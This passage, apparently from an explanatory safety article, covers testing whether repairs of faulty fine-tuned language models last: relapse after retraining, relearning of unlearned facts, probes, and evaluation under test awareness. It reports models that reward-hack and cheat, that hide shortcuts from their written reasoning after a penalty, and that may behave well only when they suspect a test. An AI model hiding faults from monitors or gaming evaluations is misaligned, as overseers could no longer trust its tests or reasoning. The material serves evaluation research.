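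The ideal reference is a model trained in the same way without the corrupted data, but a developer who had one could release it instead of repairing the deployed model. The checkpoint from before the corruption is easier to obtain, although it lacks everything the model learned later. The developer can also test the repair on a small model by training one copy with similar corruption and one without, repairing the first, and comparing the two. The developer needs several clean copies trained with different random seeds to measure how much such models differ by chance. A gap no larger than that is not evidence of a residual effect.

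### Does further training bring the fault back?

A repaired model may behave well but start misbehaving again after a little more training. A developer can test for this by training a copy further and checking whether the fault returns. He et al. ran two such tests on repaired versions of the GPT-OSS-20B cheating model, which had a fault rate of 70.3% before the repairs. They trained the repaired models on up to 2,000 examples of the cheating and, separately, on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

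| Repair | Right after repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column is the most relevant to deployed models, since developers routinely keep training them for the next release. Unrelated training roughly doubled the fault rate after every repair. This did not happen with the insecure-code fault, where training on the same reasoning data lowered the rate after SFT from 3.6% to 0.9%. Other work suggests that good behavior added late can be fragile too. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed newly trained safety behavior, even when all of them were harmless.

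If the fault returns after training on more bad examples, the result is harder to interpret, because those examples can also teach the fault from scratch. The test therefore needs a control, a model that never had the fault. In the insecure-code experiment, the model repaired by SFT was harder to corrupt than the original model, which had never been faulty. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, 500 examples of insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 8.3% to 15.1% in the repaired model and from 1.4% to 18.0% in the original. Without the second result, the first would look like a relapse. After 18,000 examples, the rate was 13.3% in the repaired model and 30.3% in the original.

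Researchers who study forgotten facts can avoid this problem. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B forget a set of hazardous facts about cybersecurity, then retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The two parts had as little as possible in common, so any recovery on the second part had to come from knowledge still in the model. One standard method cut accuracy on the facts from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the lost accuracy. With the most durable method, retraining recovered only about 18% of the loss.

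This design would not work for flattery, because a model that trains on some flattering answers will flatter on other prompts as well. The developer has to train the repaired model and a clean one on the same bad examples and compare how quickly each becomes faulty. The blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* describes one such test on a Qwen3-8B model that its author had made sycophantic and then repaired with DPO. After five training steps, the repaired model was more sycophantic than the original model was after 50. A hidden fault should produce this result, but the evidence comes from a single small experiment.

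Another test may take less compute because it needs no training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests. Starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut successful attacks on one version of Llama 3.1 8B from 85.7% to 34.9%. Adding the phrase doesn't train the model, so the ability to refuse must still have been there. A developer could start a repaired model's answer with the first few words of an old faulty answer and see whether the model continues in the same way or corrects itself. PEARL trains models to correct themselves at this point.

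### Repairs that punish a visible sign

A repair can also spoil the measurement that the developer uses to judge it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an example from Google, where a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally acting on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

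If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the fault got worse. The vocabulary stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

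The same can happen with any repair that punishes a sign of the fault instead of the fault itself. If a developer penalizes phrases such as "you're absolutely right", the model can learn to endorse false beliefs in less effusive language, and the phrases are then no longer a useful measure of sycophancy. It is safer to reward what the developer wants, such as a correct answer to a user who is wrong, and to keep at least one measure that training never uses. This is why He and colleagues checked PEARL with judges that had not supplied its rewards.

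A developer can't reliably check a repair by reading the model's reasoning, even when no penalty applies directly to that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a KL penalty, like those used in negative fine-tuning, led models to cheat while their reasoning described trying to solve the problem honestly.

### Looking inside the model

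Internal measurements could in principle show a fault that behavior does not. The most direct is a probe that predicts the fault from a model's activations. In the sycophancy experiment, a probe trained on the faulty model had an AUC (0.5 is guessing) of 0.815 on that model, 0.677 on the repaired one and 0.611 on the original, which had never had the added training. By this measure, the repair removed about two thirds of the difference between the faulty model and the original.

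Without the original model's score for comparison, 0.677 would look like clear evidence of a hidden fault, even though most of that signal was there from the beginning. A probe can also detect information about the fault in the activations that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, the developer would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the behavior changes, as Goodfire did with its own direction.

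Xiao and colleagues used activations in a different way, to explain why some repairs are easy to undo. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. According to their theory, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse along a given direction is about

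1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. A developer might therefore be able to predict whether a repair will last by measuring which directions it changed. The experiments dealt with knowledge, however, and nobody seems to have tried this on faults from preference data.

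For now, an internal trace is a reason to test further, not proof that a fault remains. For example, a developer who cares only about behavior could have ignored the trace of the Gaussian poison in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests.

### When the model suspects a test

All the behavioral tests rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as it does with real users. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored, whether or not it is being tested. The company saw this reasoning increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It considers metagaming harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and warns that it may stop appearing in the model's written reasoning.

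A repaired model may behave well only when it suspects a test, so a clean result could mean either that the repair worked or that the model recognized the questions. Its reasoning may not reveal which. Standard benchmark questions are probably the easiest to recognize. A developer can replay real conversations in which the fault appeared, along with new ones from ordinary traffic, and compare the fault rate there with the rate on the formal tests. If the model does clearly better on the formal tests than on similar requests from real users, the clean test result doesn't reliably predict how it will behave after release.
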